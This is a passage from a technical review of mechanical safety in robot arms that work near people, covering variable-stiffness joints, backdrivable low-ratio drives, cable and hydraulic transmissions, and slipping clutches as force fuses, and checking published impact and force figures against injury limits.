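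That last result assumed that stiffness could change instantly. In *Optimization and Fail–Safety Analysis of Antagonistic Actuation for pHRI*, Boccadamo, Schiavi and colleagues instead modeled a joint driven by two opposed motors, each with 7.5 N·m of torque and a reflected inertia of 0.6 kg·m². They compared it with a constant-spring joint that had the same total torque and inertia. When the move had to start and end at a stiffness of 16 N·m/rad, the variable joint took 2.4 s and the constant-spring joint 3.15 s. At 0.2 N·m/rad, the variable joint took 2.65 s and the constant-spring joint 3.6 s.

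Variable stiffness therefore saved about a quarter of the time even with a realistic mechanism. The comparison somewhat favors variable stiffness, though, because the constant spring had to match the stiffness required at the ends of the move, and neither value is necessarily the fastest for a constant spring.

### A force limit in place of HIC

Boccadamo and colleagues set their injury limit at a HIC of 100 m^2.5/s⁴. The unit shows that they, too, entered acceleration in m/s² instead of multiples of g. On the standard scale, their limit is about 0.33, far below any value that risks brain injury.

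The mistaken limit happens to be plausible as a limit on force. It allows a rigid version of the light joint from the discussion of constant springs to hit a free head with about 140 N, the same force that ISO's guidance permits for pressing on the back of a hand.

The basic preference for a light effective mass survives the change to a force limit, but the gain is smaller. For a free head of mass mH and a robot of effective mass mR, the permitted speed is proportional to

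- (1 + mH ÷ mR)^0.7 under a HIC limit
- (1 + mH ÷ mR)^0.5 under a force limit

Fully decoupling the rotor of the light joint raises its permitted speed fivefold under the HIC limit but only about threefold under the force limit. For an arm with 13 kg of reflected motor mass and a 4 kg link, the permitted speed rises by 40% under the HIC limit and 27% under the force limit.

The case for changing stiffness during a move is weaker still when the robot hits a hard part of the body. The Pisa group's calculations assumed contact through soft rubber, which requires a very soft joint to keep the rotor's inertia from adding to the impact. Against a jaw or forehead, the slight flexibility of DLR's Lightweight Robot III is enough. A designer could keep that stiffness for the whole move and get both accuracy and decoupling. Variable stiffness still allows a faster safe move where the contact is soft,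 or where the task needs a joint much stiffer than the Lightweight Robot's. The minimum-time measure also does not cover crushing, where a softer setting only delays the final force.

### Impact tests

Schiavi and colleagues tested whether a softer setting reduces the acceleration of a struck object. They mounted a 17 cm, 135 g aluminium bar on the VSA-II and swung it into a small mass carrying an accelerometer. They repeated the test at the same speed with several stiffness settings.

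The acceleration traces had two peaks, the first from the link and the second from the motors and gears. Softer settings delayed the second peak, which lowered the HIC values. All the HIC values were below 0.024, but they don't correspond to any level of human injury, because the struck mass was a scaled-down stand-in for a head. The setup also favoured decoupling, because the bar's effective mass at its tip was only about 45 g and the motors drove it through 134:1 gearboxes. The tests confirm that the mechanism isolates the rotor, but they don't show how much an arm with heavier links would gain.

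A French mechanism called V2SOM softens by itself in a collision. Its cam is shaped so that the joint is stiff near its centre and gives way more and more easily as it deflects. Ayoubi, Laribi and colleagues (2020), in *Safe pHRI via the Variable Stiffness Safety-Oriented Mechanism (V2SOM)*, describe the intended torque as

torque = maximum torque × (1 − e^(−s × deflection))

where s is a constant that sets how quickly the torque levels off. The softening needs no sensor, motor or decision. A motor adjusts only the maximum torque, to suit the load.

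In simulated collisions with a head, V2SOM lowered HIC by over 70% and peak force by 10 to 40% compared with a constant spring. The two springs gave the same torque at 80% of V2SOM's maximum. The simulated contact was soft, at 1,500 N/m, less than a sixtieth as stiff as an upper jaw. That gives the joint plenty of time to yield, so the reductions probably don't carry over to a hard blow to the face. *Safety performance of a variable stiffness actuator for collaborative robots* extends the simulations to a KUKA iiwa arm with V2SOM in two joints and also reports a safety benefit.

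Ayoubi and colleagues ran two physical collision tests with a human subject, at joint speeds of 90 and 32 degrees per second. The mechanism deflected, signalled the collision to the controller and returned to its normal range within 180 and 140 ms, respectively. They did not report contact force or HIC, so the tests show that the mechanism responds to a collision but not how well it protects the person.

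The most direct test of changing stiffness on contact involved a knife. Hasanen, Awad and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Supernumerary Robotic Limb based on Variable Stiffness Actuators for Hemiplegic Patients*, built an extra arm to help people with one paralysed arm to cut their food. They programmed it to stab a piece of pork with a steak knife at various speeds, and measured the force and depth of each cut. In every test, the controller cut the motor torque when it detected the collision. The joints were in one of three states:

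- soft (70 N·m/rad) throughout
- stiff (8,000 N·m/rad) throughout
- stiff until the controller detected contact, then softening as fast as possible

The stiff joints always produced the deepest cuts and the highest forces. Joints that softened on contact did better, and joints that were soft before contact did best. The collision lasted less than 60 ms, but the joints needed 450 ms to go from stiff to soft. With soft joints, the knife didn't penetrate at 0.48 m/s, and Hasanen and colleagues limited the arm to 0.4 m/s. That limit relies on collision detection as well as soft joints, so a designer can't infer from it what speed would be safe if the sensors failed.

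### Soft before contact

Mehta and Losey object that changing stiffness requires a control decision and can't happen instantly in a collision, and the knife tests are consistent with this. The table adds Hasanen and colleagues' joint to designs that Aiple and colleagues compared, including their own Dyrac.

| Joint | How it varies stiffness | Maximum torque | Time to change stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
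| BAVS | Opposed motors with cams | 8 N·m | 14 ms |
| Dyrac | Movable lever pivot | 7 N·m | 50–120 ms |
| VSA-Cube | Opposed motors with hardening springs | 3 N·m | 180–320 ms |
| FSJ | Cam | 67 N·m | 330 ms |
| Wearable limb | Adjustable transmission | 35 N·m | 450 ms |
| vsaUT-II | Movable lever pivot | 60 N·m | 500 ms |
| AwAS-II | Movable lever pivot | 80 N·m | 800 ms |
| MACCEPA | Adjustable lever length | 70 N·m | 2,600 ms |

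A blow to the head at 2 m/s lasts 6 to 10 ms, so even the quickest of these joints would respond too late. The joints strong enough to hold up a useful load are slow, and all those with a torque of 35 N·m or more take at least a third of a second to respond.

Defenders of variable-stiffness actuators argue that the joint should never need to soften during a collision, because the planner softens it before the arm speeds up. Hasanen and colleagues did this on their limb. In a six-second move, the joints were stiff only for the first and last half-second, and the knife still finished within 3 mm of its target. But a faulty controller could move the arm at top speed with its joints at their stiffest, and an intrinsic safety rating has to allow for that. V2SOM avoids this problem because its softening is purely mechanical, but its torque threshold takes 1.6 s to change. If the arm puts down a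 heavy load and then hits someone, the threshold may still be set for the load.

### Links that outrun their motors

Soft settings also bring back the hazard of a link that moves faster than its motor. In *Kick it with Elasticity*, Haddadin and colleagues calculated how much faster the link can move when the motor's speed is limited and the spring's stiffness is constant. The doubling described earlier takes half a period of the link's natural oscillation. If the motor first runs backwards for half a period, the link reaches four times the motor's speed. Each further half-period adds another two times the motor's speed, until the motor reaches its torque limit. A real motor can't reverse instantly, and with smooth reversals the factors of two and four fall to about 1.6 and 3.1.

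The VS-Joint came close to these values. In Wolf and Hirzinger's throwing test, the motor reached 216 degrees per second and the link 588, a gain of 2.7. They calculated that the joint could throw a ball 6.5 m, compared with 0.9 m for a rigid one. The stiffness motor contributed by compressing the springs further while the joint was deflected. In the kicking tests, the link reached about 490 degrees per second with the motor at 200. Haddadin and colleagues give the limit as

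maximum link speed = maximum motor speed + √(2E ÷ J)

where E is the energy in the spring and J is the link's inertia. For the kicking leg, with an inertia of about 0.57 kg·m², the extra speed corresponds to roughly 7 J.

The faster link also hit harder. With a rigid joint, the foot struck a football at 3.05 m/s with a force of 144 N. With the variable-stiffness joint, it struck at 6.65 m/s with 343 to 359 N. Haddadin and colleagues wanted this result for robot football, but the faster foot would also hit a person's shin harder.

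Ayoubi and colleagues reply that a joint that is stiff in normal use stores little energy, and they designed V2SOM that way. V2SOM can still store 2.98 J when fully deflected. If all that energy went into the heavier link from their collision tests, the link would turn at about 330 degrees per second, ten times its speed in the test. A joint with less spring travel would store less energy but have less room to cushion a blow.

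### When the stiffness setting fails

An actuator's stiffness after a power failure depends on its mechanism. The VSA-II is softest when its motors apply no opposing torque. If they lose power, the springs tend to unwind towards the soft setting, provided gearbox friction is low enough. Its predecessor, the VSA-I, needed motor torque to become soft, so a loss of power could leave it stiff. A mechanism that uses a self-locking screw to hold its setting keeps that setting when the motor loses power.

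Boccadamo and colleagues simulated a wider set of faults during a pick-and-place move: broken springs, and motors that stuck at their current torque, lost all torque or jumped to full torque. After each fault the arm had time to gain speed before it hit someone. With two opposed motors of 1.5 N·m each, the worst HIC was around the researchers' limit of 100 m^2.5/s⁴. A constant-spring joint and a Stanford-style joint, both optimised to complete the same move in about 3 s, far exceeded that limit when their motors jumped to full torque.

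This result is the best reply to the objection that a second motor only adds ways to fail. Boccadamo and colleagues explain that it arose because variable stiffness reached the same speed with much smaller motors. The protection after a fault therefore comes mainly from weak motors, and a task that needs more torque would reduce it. Their earlier design, with motors five times as strong, made its moves in 2.4 to 2.65 s, but they don't report its behaviour after a fault. The simulations also share the weaknesses of HIC and leave out crushing. *Toward soft robots you can depend on* (Filippini, Sen and Bicchi, 2008) also analysed the dependability of variable-stiffness joints.

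The extra hardware also adds weight and bulk. The VS-Joint's mechanism weighs 1.4 kg and V2SOM weighs 0.97 kg. Putting a V2SOM in each of the seven joints of a 14 kg arm would increase its weight by almost half, and the units near the hand would raise the arm's effective mass. Hasanen and colleagues say the main drawback of their limb is its bulk, which they attribute to its large motors and gearboxes.

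### Current research aims

Recent work often focuses on making these joints tougher and easier to control. *WAVE* (2025) uses a worm gear, which the joint can't drive backwards, to stop external forces from reaching the motor that sets the joint's angle, so the spring absorbs the shock instead. This protects the robot from collisions, but a person can't push such a motor out of the way.

These actuators are difficult to control because the controller must set position and stiffness at once without letting one disturb the other. *Simulation Modeling and Control of an Elastic Shaping Antagonistic Variable Stiffness Actuator* (2026) covers the modelling and control of a joint with opposed motors. *AMC26* (2026) addresses robust position control for a spring-driven joint with variable stiffness. *DSO-VSA* (2025) presents a rehabilitation robot joint whose stiffness is independent of its output.

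Another concern is that opposed motors consume power just by pulling against each other. *Muscle Coactivation in the Sky* treats this as a tradeoff in which the extra energy gives a faster response.

Other designers want variable stiffness for explosive movements such as throwing and hammering. Aiple and colleagues built Dyrac so that a remote operator could use a robot to swing a hammer. People hammer at about 5 Hz with a peak speed of 20 rad/s, and the prototype reached 16 rad/s. Aiple and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing the stiffness during the stroke raised the hammer's peak speed by 30%. A joint used for hammering should be soft when it moves fast because that makes the blow harder.

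Mehta and Losey prefer their damped constant spring for arms that work near people. It has no stiff setting, so a fault cannot leave the joint stuck in one.

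## Backdrivable drives

A designer can also leave out the spring and make the motor and gears easy to push backwards. When a person pushes on the link of a backdrivable joint, the gears and rotor turn with it. The person has to overcome friction before the unpowered arm moves at all, and has to push harder to move it quickly because of its inertia. Higher inertia also makes the arm hit a person harder at a given speed.

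### Yielding without a spring

Backdrivability is different from compliance. Farajtabar and Charbonneau define a compliant actuator as one that outside forces can easily move away from its equilibrium position, for example because it contains a spring. The spring pulls the link back afterwards. An unpowered backdrivable joint has no position to return to, so the link stays where the person leaves it unless gravity pulls it down. A joint can have either property without the other. A soft spring behind a worm gear gives way by some degrees and then holds firm, while a motor bolted directly to its link contains no spring and turns freely. (Usage varies. Gealy, McKinley and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-Direct Drive for Low-Cost Compliant Robotic Manipulation*, count backdrivability as a passive form of compliance.)

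Software can imitate backdrivability by making a robot arm yield when someone pushes it. Gealy and colleagues point out that the harmonic drives in the KUKA LBR and Franka arms need additional sensors to behave this way. When the power is off, the person has to push against the gears.

### What resists the push

A gearbox makes the motor's friction feel larger at the joint, just as it multiplies the motor's torque. Leaving aside losses that grow with load,

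backdriving torque = N × drag at the motor + drag at the joint

Blue, the arm that Gealy and colleagues built at Berkeley, uses 7.125:1 belt drives. Pushing one motor backwards through its belt takes 0.89 N·m at the joint, of which 0.47 N·m is cogging, the pull of the motor's magnets on its iron teeth. Through a 100:1 gearbox, the same cogging would take 6.6 N·m to overcome. Someone pushing on the arm's hand, 0.7 m from the joint, would need 9 N to overcome the cogging through the gearbox, compared with 0.7 N through the belt.

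Friction between gear teeth also grows with the load on them. In a worm gear, it can grow as fast as the force a person applies to the joint, so the joint doesn't move however hard they push.

Rotor inertia felt at the joint rises even faster than friction as the gear ratio N increases, because the gearbox multiplies it by N². One of Blue's rotors adds 0.025 kg·m² at the joint. Behind a 100:1 gearbox, the same rotor would add 5 kg·m², equivalent to about 10 kg at the hand.

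### Direct drive and cables

A direct-drive motor turns the joint without gears, so it has the least friction and reflected inertia. It is also weak for its weight. Wensing, Wang and colleagues calculated in *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah* that a direct-drive motor for the Cheetah, a four-legged running robot, would have to be 76 cm across. Direct drive suits arms that only gesture. *Quori* (2021) describes a social humanoid with direct-drive arm motors, a torque limit and a friction wheel that slips under overload. Its designers stated that carrying a payload or applying force was not a goal.

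Cables let a designer put heavy motors in the base, so the arm doesn't have to move them. MIT's Whole-Arm Manipulator works this way, and some household humanoids also use tendons. *SAQIEL* (Suzuki, Bando et al., 2024) puts all ten motors of a seven-joint arm in its base and guides the cables over small swivelling pulleys. The moving parts weigh 1.5 kg, compared with 17.7 kg for a commercial cobot of similar length. The arm's calculated maximum effective mass at the hand is 0.94 kg, compared with 2.6 kg for a human arm. Two earlier arms that carry their elbow and wrist motors in the upper arm have maximums of 1.5 and 2.1 kg.

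The figure of 0.94 kg leaves out the rotors. SAQIEL has no gearboxes, but each motor winds its cable onto a pulley with a radius of 5 mm, and the cable pulls about 90 mm from the shoulder's axis, which amounts to a gear ratio of 18:1. If each rotor had an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m², the four motors that mainly drive the shoulder would add about 0.2 kg at the hand, and the arm would still be very light.

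*Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons* (Guist, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes PAMY2, an arm driven by air muscles in its base instead of electric motors. PAMY2 produced impact forces similar to those of the Franka Panda and UR5e cobots while moving about four times as fast. If the contact was equally stiff in each test, the clamped-impact formula gives PAMY2 about a sixteenth of the cobots' effective mass. But Guist and colleagues also ran PAMY2 at 12 m/s in table tennis. By the impact formula, even a robot with an effective mass of 0.4 kg would break an upper jaw at less than a third of that speed.

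Cables stretch, and pulleys add friction. *Design of a Compact Cable-driven 4-DoF Salamander Robotic Limb* (2026) compares a cable-driven limb with a direct-drive one. The cables reduced mass and inertia, but one joint followed commands less accurately, presumably because its long cable stretched. Routing and tensioning the cables also made maintenance harder.

### Low-ratio gears and large motors

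A motor produces more torque if its magnets act further from the axis, so low-ratio drives pair a wide, flat motor with a single stage of gears or belts. Wensing and colleagues show that it is only partly true to explain this design by saying that a low ratio reduces reflected inertia. If a designer doubles a motor's radius and shortens it to keep its mass the same, its torque roughly doubles, so it needs only half the gear ratio. Its rotor inertia quadruples, but halving the ratio reduces the effect of that inertia at the joint by a factor of four, so the reflected inertia is unchanged. The wider motor's advantage is that it needs fewer gears, which reduces friction and weight.

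The MIT Cheetah's leg motors have a gear ratio of 5.8:1 and a reflected inertia of 0.0102 kg·m². Wensing and colleagues compared them with the motors of HUBO, a humanoid with 160:1 gearing. HUBO's rotors have about a ninetieth of the inertia of the Cheetah's, but their reflected inertia is about eight times as high, at 0.0852 kg·m². The drawback of the Cheetah's design is its weight, since each pair of leg motors weighs 2 kg and the gears and frame bring the module to 3.65 kg.

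Blue applies the same approach to an arm. Its belts carry torque along the links, so the motors can sit closer to the shoulder, which lowers the arm's inertia by about 30%. Its published inertia of 0.75 kg·m² gives an effective mass of about 1.5 kg at full reach. At its published top speed of 2.1 m/s, the impact formula gives a force of 700 N on an upper jaw that is free to move, slightly above the 660 N that breaks it. The controller limits the arm to this speed, but on a 48 V supply the motors' speed rating allows about 3.4 m/s at the hand.

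A "low-ratio" arm may still have a joint with fairly high gearing. *RoboCopilot* (2025) describes an arm that uses off-the-shelf motors with 9:1 gearing at the shoulder but 40:1 at the elbow. For the same rotor, the reflected inertia is about 20 times as high at 40:1 as at 9:1.

### Water and air in the transmission

In a fluid transmission, a motor in the base pushes a piston, and a hose carries the pressure to a second piston at the joint. Sliding seals cause friction, so Whitney, Chen and colleagues used rolling rubber diaphragms instead in *A Hybrid Hydrostatic Transmission and Human-Safe Haptic Telepresence Robot*. Their joint actuator weighs 120 g and has a continuous torque of 4.5 N·m, with static friction of only 0.025 N·m. Hoses are also easier than cables to route through several joints. However, each joint needs its own motor, large enough for that joint's maximum load.

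In *A Lightweight Force-Controllable Wearable Arm Based on Magnetorheological-Hydrostatic Actuators*, Véronneau, Denis and colleagues (2022) put a clutch between the motor and the water line. The clutch, which contains a fluid that grips harder in a magnetic field, keeps the motor's inertia from reaching the arm.

The water also adds inertia. In a hose with about a tenth of the piston's area, water moves almost ten times as fast as the piston, so each gram adds about 90 grams of reflected mass at the piston. Véronneau and colleagues give the water's reflected mass there as 9.65 kg. Because the piston pulls the joint from only about 22 mm off its axis, this is equivalent to about 0.02 kg per line at a hand half a metre from the joint.

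These designs make the arm lighter by moving weight elsewhere in the system. *Low-Level Force-Control of MR-Hydrostatic Actuators* (2022), for example, describes a similar arm with an 18 kg power unit.

The table compares the published figures.

| Arm or actuator | Ratio | Resistance to a push | Strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAQIEL, cables | About 18:1 at the shoulder | 0.94 kg at the hand, without rotors | Lifted 3.7 kg | – |
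| PAMY2, cables and air muscles | – | 1.3 kg of moving mass | – | About €14,185 in parts |
| Blue, belts | 7.125:1 | About 1.5 kg at the hand; 0.89 N·m per belt | 2 kg continuous payload | $3,328 in parts |
| RoboCopilot arm, gears | 9:1 to 40:1 | – | 20 N·m shoulder motors | Under $2,000 for actuators |
| Whitney and colleagues' joint, water and air | 1:1 | 0.025 N·m | 4.5 N·m | – |
| Véronneau and colleagues' arm, clutch and water | – | About 0.02 kg at the hand per water line | 39 N·m shoulder, 25 N·m elbow | – |

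Gealy and colleagues estimated that Blue could sell for under $5,000 if a factory made at least 1,500. They gave prices of $135,000 for the Whole-Arm Manipulator and $29,900 for the Franka arm.

### Why a low ratio runs hot

A motor that holds up a load without moving does no useful work, but current still flows through its windings and heats them:

heat = current² × resistance

Torque is proportional to current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. Engineers describe a motor by its motor constant, Km, the torque it produces per square root of a watt of heat. The motor has to supply only 1/N of the joint's torque, so, ignoring gear losses,

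heat = (joint torque ÷ (N × Km))²

Blue's motors have a Km of 0.33 N·m per √W. The table shows what one of them would do with different gearing.

| Gear ratio | Heat while holding 10 N·m | Heat while holding 20 N·m | Reflected inertia | Mass added at 0.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 918 W | 3,670 W | 0.0005 kg·m² | 0.001 kg |
| 7.125:1 | 18 W | 72 W | 0.025 kg·m² | 0.05 kg |
| 28.5:1 | 1.1 W | 4.5 W | 0.41 kg·m² | 0.8 kg |
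| 100:1 | 0.09 W | 0.4 W | 5 kg·m² | 10 kg |

Raising the gear ratio from 7.125:1 to 28.5:1 cuts the heat produced at a given torque to a sixteenth but multiplies the reflected inertia by 16. The product of the two is the same in every row of the table, so changing the gearing reduces one only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better motor, which usually means a larger one. Seven of Blue's motors together weigh 3.6 kg, about 40% of the arm's weight.

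With a fan, Blue's two shoulder motors can together dissipate 40 W of heat. Gealy and colleagues put the resulting continuous torque at about 20 N·m, enough to hold only 0.5 kg with the arm fully extended. Blue's 2 kg payload figure is for a partly bent arm. Because the motors take time to warm up, the arm can also hold 2 kg at full extension for about two minutes, but it then has to rest for seven.

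Gealy and colleagues argue that this suits household work, since people also lift heavy things only briefly and close to the body. But a trapped person would be hurt long before overheating forced the motor to stop.

Changing gear during use avoids the compromise. *A two-speed actuator for robotics with fast seamless gear shifting* (2024) describes a joint with a small ratio for fast movement and a large one for heavy loads. In the large ratio the joint is not backdrivable, so it can hold a load without using energy. However, the arm is also strongest in this ratio, and a person caught by it would be unable to push it back.

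### Impulse in collisions

In *Reacting to Contact*, Bhatia, Mason and Johnson (2022) compared a direct-drive motor with the same motor behind a 9:1 gearbox. Each swung a short link into a fixed force sensor, and the controller reversed the motor when the motor current indicated contact. They measured the impulse, which is force added up over the time of contact.

The geared motor delivered a much larger impulse than the direct-drive version. Fitting a collision model to the measurements gave an impact mass of about 0.12 kg for direct drive and 20 kg for the geared motor. The 20 kg estimate is unreliable because the model fitted the geared motor poorly. Even if the whole 0.12 kg came from the rotor, a 9:1 gear ratio would raise it only to about 10 kg. The controller also detected contact at about 3 N with direct drive but at 41 N with the gearbox, because the gearbox's friction and inertia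 masked smaller forces.

In both versions the impulse fell as speed rose, over the range tested. Bhatia and colleagues explain that a slow link takes longer to build up enough force for the controller to notice, and the motor keeps pushing until then. In their model, the impulse up to the moment of detection is

impulse = m × v + F² ÷ (2 × k × v)

where m is the impact mass, v the speed, F the force at which the controller detects contact, and k the stiffness of the link and its controller together. With the values for the direct-drive motor at its softer setting, slowing from 0.3 to 0.1 m/s raises this impulse from 0.06 to 0.11 N·s.

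Fast contact can be more dangerous than slow contact with the same impulse. A push of 3 N for one second and a blow of 600 N for 5 milliseconds both deliver 3 N·s, but only the blow comes close to breaking a jaw. Bhatia and colleagues chose impulse over peak force because it also reflects how quickly a robot senses and reacts. Impulse therefore combines intrinsic and active safety, and only the m × v term would remain if the controller failed.

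Wensing and colleagues calculated how much of an impulse a robot's mechanics remove by themselves. Their impact mitigation factor compares the impulse on a robot with the impulse on the same robot with all its joints locked. It ranges from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for no impulse. The Cheetah's factor averaged 90% of what it would be with springs in the joints, while HUBO's averaged 52%, partly because it has heavy motors low in its legs. The calculation is for feet striking the ground, but the physics of decoupling a heavy rotor is the same when an arm hits a person.

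A low-ratio drive can provide most of a spring's benefit without slowing the joint's response. In Wensing and colleagues' simplified model of the Cheetah's leg, adding a spring of 70 N·m/rad reduced the leg's lowest natural frequency from about 80 Hz to 13.5 Hz.

### Getting free when the power fails

Suzuki and colleagues value backdrivability mainly as protection against crushing and clamping. If the motors lose power, a backdrivable arm presses on a trapped person only with its own weight and that of its load, and the person can push it away.

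Blue shows how much effort this might take. Friction in a joint with two motors is at most 2.6 N·m, or about 4 N at a hand 0.7 m away. Judging from the payload figures, the outstretched arm's weight exerts another 11 to 17 N·m about the shoulder. A person under the hand would have to push up with 20 to 28 N, plus about 20 N if the arm were holding 2 kg. Most adults could do that. A person pushing up on the loaded arm only 10 cm from the shoulder would need about 300 N. An arm that pins someone from the side is easier to move because gravity doesn't hold it there.

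Backdrivability also lets an arm fall when its power fails, which can injure anyone underneath. A brake that closes without power keeps the arm up, but it also keeps anyone pinned by the arm trapped until someone releases the brake. Self-locking gears have the same effect and may have no release. Whitney concludes that an arm has to be counterbalanced to be both backdrivable and safe in a power failure, since a balanced arm needs no brake to stay up.

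Fluid drives offer another way to release the force. In Whitney, Chen and colleagues' design, a shared air line keeps every joint under pressure. They suggest giving the line a small leak that a compressor constantly makes up for. If the power fails, the compressor stops, the pressure drops and the joints lose their force. The arm may still fall on the person, so it would need balancing too.

Grippers also benefit from backdrivability. Blue's gripper closes with 60 N, but when it has no power, a person can open it with 24 N or less.

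### A backdrivable joint at full torque

Backdrivability doesn't limit how hard a powered arm can press. Once a body part blocks the link, low reflected inertia no longer helps. Blue's shoulder can produce about 35 N·m in a burst, enough to press with 50 N at full reach and 350 N at 10 cm from the joint.

Low friction makes the robot press slightly harder on a person, and helps only when the person pushes back. Suppose a motor supplies 35 N·m at the joint before friction. With 1 N·m of friction, the joint presses with 34 N·m and gives way when the person pushes with more than 36 N·m. With 10 N·m of friction, it presses with 25 N·m but doesn't give way until the person exceeds 45 N·m.

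Fluid drives can also press hard. Nakamura, Noda and Nakata (2026), in *A Water-Hydraulic, Electronics-Free Robotic Hand*, measured up to 144 N at a fingertip, just above the 140 N that ISO's guidance allows for pressing on the back of a person's hand. They measured this force at 7.5 MPa, above the robotic hand's intended maximum of 5 MPa.

The motor's heat limit doesn't solve this problem because, as *Physical AI* (2026) explains, a joint may briefly produce more torque than it can sustain. Whitney points out that a motor large enough to hold up an unbalanced arm continuously therefore needs an electronic torque limit to be safe. If that limit fails, the motor can draw as much current as its supply allows. Judging from the motor data, Blue's shoulder could then produce roughly 50 N·m, two and a half times what it can sustain.

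## Mechanical fuses: clutches, slipping joints and breakaway mounts

A mechanical fuse is a part that slips, yields or detaches when the force or torque through it passes a set threshold, so it can cap a joint's torque even if the motor's electronic limit fails. If Blue's shoulder motors drove the joint through a clutch that slipped at 25 N·m, they could apply no more torque than that, however much current they drew.

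A fuse is rigid below its threshold, so the arm can place its hand as accurately as a conventional arm. At the threshold the fuse gives way and the torque stops rising or drops, so it can limit how hard the arm crushes someone, whereas a spring yields to any force and only delays crushing.

A mechanical fuse provides intrinsic safety because the overload itself trips it. An emergency stop can also cut the force, but only after a sensor has detected the contact and the motors or brakes have responded. Many designs add active safety with a switch that stops the robot once the fuse has tripped.

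### Parts that slip and parts that let go

A friction clutch squeezes a stack of discs together. Every other disc turns with the motor and the rest turn with the link, so all the rubbing surfaces add to the torque:

slipping torque = friction coefficient × pressing force × mean radius × number of rubbing surfaces

Nicolas Lauzier and his supervisor Clément Gosselin, at Université Laval, worked on fuses for robots that share a task with people. Lauzier (2011), in *Mécanismes de sécurité pour l’interaction physique humain-robot*, describes four clutches with 46 thin aluminium discs each. A small motor and screw compress the discs through springs, and a pressing force of 24 N is enough to transmit more than 20 N·m of torque.

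A friction clutch keeps transmitting roughly its threshold torque while it slips. Wang, Schmitz and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Series Clutch Actuators With a High Torque-to-Weight Ratio*, used this property for collision safety and to control torque without feedback. The motor's surplus work turns into heat, so a slipping clutch, unlike a wound spring, stores no energy that could throw the arm when a trapped person gets free.

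In a ball-and-detent limiter, a spring presses balls into a ring of holes. An overload forces the balls out, and the limiter then transmits only its own friction to the link. If the holes line up with the balls at only one angle, the joint always re-engages in a known position. A friction clutch can come to rest at any angle, so the robot needs another sensor to measure the link's position. Lauzier judged commercial ball limiters precise and fairly cheap, but too heavy for an arm.

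Jae-Bok Song's group at Korea University built joints that collapse. Park, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Safe link mechanism based on passive compliance for safe human-robot collision*, combined springs with a linkage, and *A Nonlinear Stiffness Safe Joint Mechanism Design for Human Robot Interaction* presents a version with a double slider. In an idealised double slider, one end of a short bar slides along the direction of the push, and the other end slides at right angles to it, against a spring. If the bar lies at an angle γ to the push,

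push needed to move the bar = spring force ÷ tan γ

When the bar is at 10 degrees, the push must reach 5.7 times the spring force to move it. At 30 degrees, 1.7 times is enough, so even if the spring force has doubled by then, the resistance has fallen by almost 40%. In static and dynamic collision tests, the Korean joint stayed very stiff below its threshold and abruptly lost its stiffness above it. *Design of safety mechanism for an industrial manipulator* adapts the device to arms with a higher payload.

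Véronneau and colleagues used magnetorheological clutches in their arm. These clutches contain a magnetic fluid, and the current in a coil sets the torque at which the clutch slips. Pisetskyi and colleagues favour them because they make a joint inherently compliant. But they transmit very little torque without current, and if a clutch stands idle for too long, its magnetic particles can settle out of the fluid, which may make it unusable.

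A breakaway mount puts the fuse between the wrist and the tool. It holds the tool rigidly until the contact force passes a threshold, then gives way.

### Setting the threshold

A fuse that trips during normal work is useless, so its threshold has to satisfy

threshold > torque to hold up the arm and load + torque to accelerate them + task force × lever arm

Kim, Park and Song (2008), in *Selection of Optimal Stiffness of Safety Mechanism for a Manipulator*, worked out the threshold torque for the third joint of an industrial arm with a 6 kg load. Holding the load stationary took up to 53.4 N·m. Accelerating and braking raised the requirement to 71 N·m, and moving all the joints at once raised it to 80 N·m, which they used as the threshold.

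This threshold is high for a person underneath. By their figures, the load sits roughly 0.6 m from the joint. If the arm is level and comes down on someone's hand, gravity adds to the torque that the fuse lets through:

(80 + 53.4) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 220 N

That is well over ISO's 140 N limit for pressing on a hand. When the same arm pushes upwards, it also has to carry its load, which leaves only (80 − 53.4) ÷ 0.6, or about 44 N, for pushing. The fuse works as designed in both cases, but it can't cap the force below what the job needs. The weight uses up part of the fuse's threshold when the arm pushes up and makes contact more dangerous when it pushes down.

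A high threshold still helps in a fast impact. Lauzier simulated one joint of the PUMA 560 hitting a head at 2 m/s, with the clutch set to slip at the motor's full torque of 89.4 N·m. The arm keeps its full strength at this setting, but the clutch does nothing against slow pressing because the motor can't exceed the threshold. In a collision, though, the rotor's inertia drives the torque well past what the motor alone can produce. The simulated clutch is so stiff that it slips once the rotor is 0.2 mm ahead of the link, measured at the end of the link.

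With a rigid joint and no cover, the simulated force was about 1,710 N on a head that could move and 2,460 N on a clamped one. The motor contributes 4.4 kg of effective mass and the link 3.4 kg. By the impact formulas, disconnecting the motor lowers the force by about 18% on the free head and 34% on the clamped one. A spring lowered the force about as much in these simulations. When the motor inertia was ten times that of the link, the force on the clamped head rose to 5,550 N with a rigid joint. With a clutch, the extra inertia had almost no effect, while a spring only delayed its effect to a second peak that could exceed the first.

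### One threshold, many hand forces

A clutch limits the torque at a joint, but the force this allows against a person depends on the arm's posture. In the arm with half-metre links from the discussion of crushing, a 20 N·m elbow clutch caps the outward force at 57 N when the elbow is at a right angle and at 230 N when it is 20 degrees from straight.

One answer is to change the thresholds as the arm moves. *Series Clutch Actuators for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes an electronically adjustable clutch behind every joint. The controller computes settings from the posture, so that the largest static force at the hand stays at a chosen level. For each joint,

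threshold = force the hand must be able to exert × largest lever arm + torque from the arm's weight

Lauzier gives an example with three links, each 1 m long and weighing 5 N, in one fixed posture.

| Thresholds, from the base outwards | Force available in every direction | Largest force in any direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 15 and 10 N·m | 4 N | 27 N |
| 31, 17 and 12 N·m | 10 N | 31 N |
| 46, 27 and 20 N·m | 18 N | 50 N |

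The settings in the top row are arbitrary. The clutch at the base uses 12 of its 20 N·m to hold up the arm, so the hand can press with only 4 N in its weakest direction (the useful force) but 27 N in its strongest (the worst case). The optimised settings in the second row more than double the useful force and raise the worst case by only 4 N, but the worst case is still nearly three times the useful force.

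An arm with spare joints can also hold its hand in the same place in different postures. In a simulation of a four-joint arm with the hand force capped at 100 N, choosing among these postures raised the force available in every direction by about 10%, but that force stayed below 40 N.

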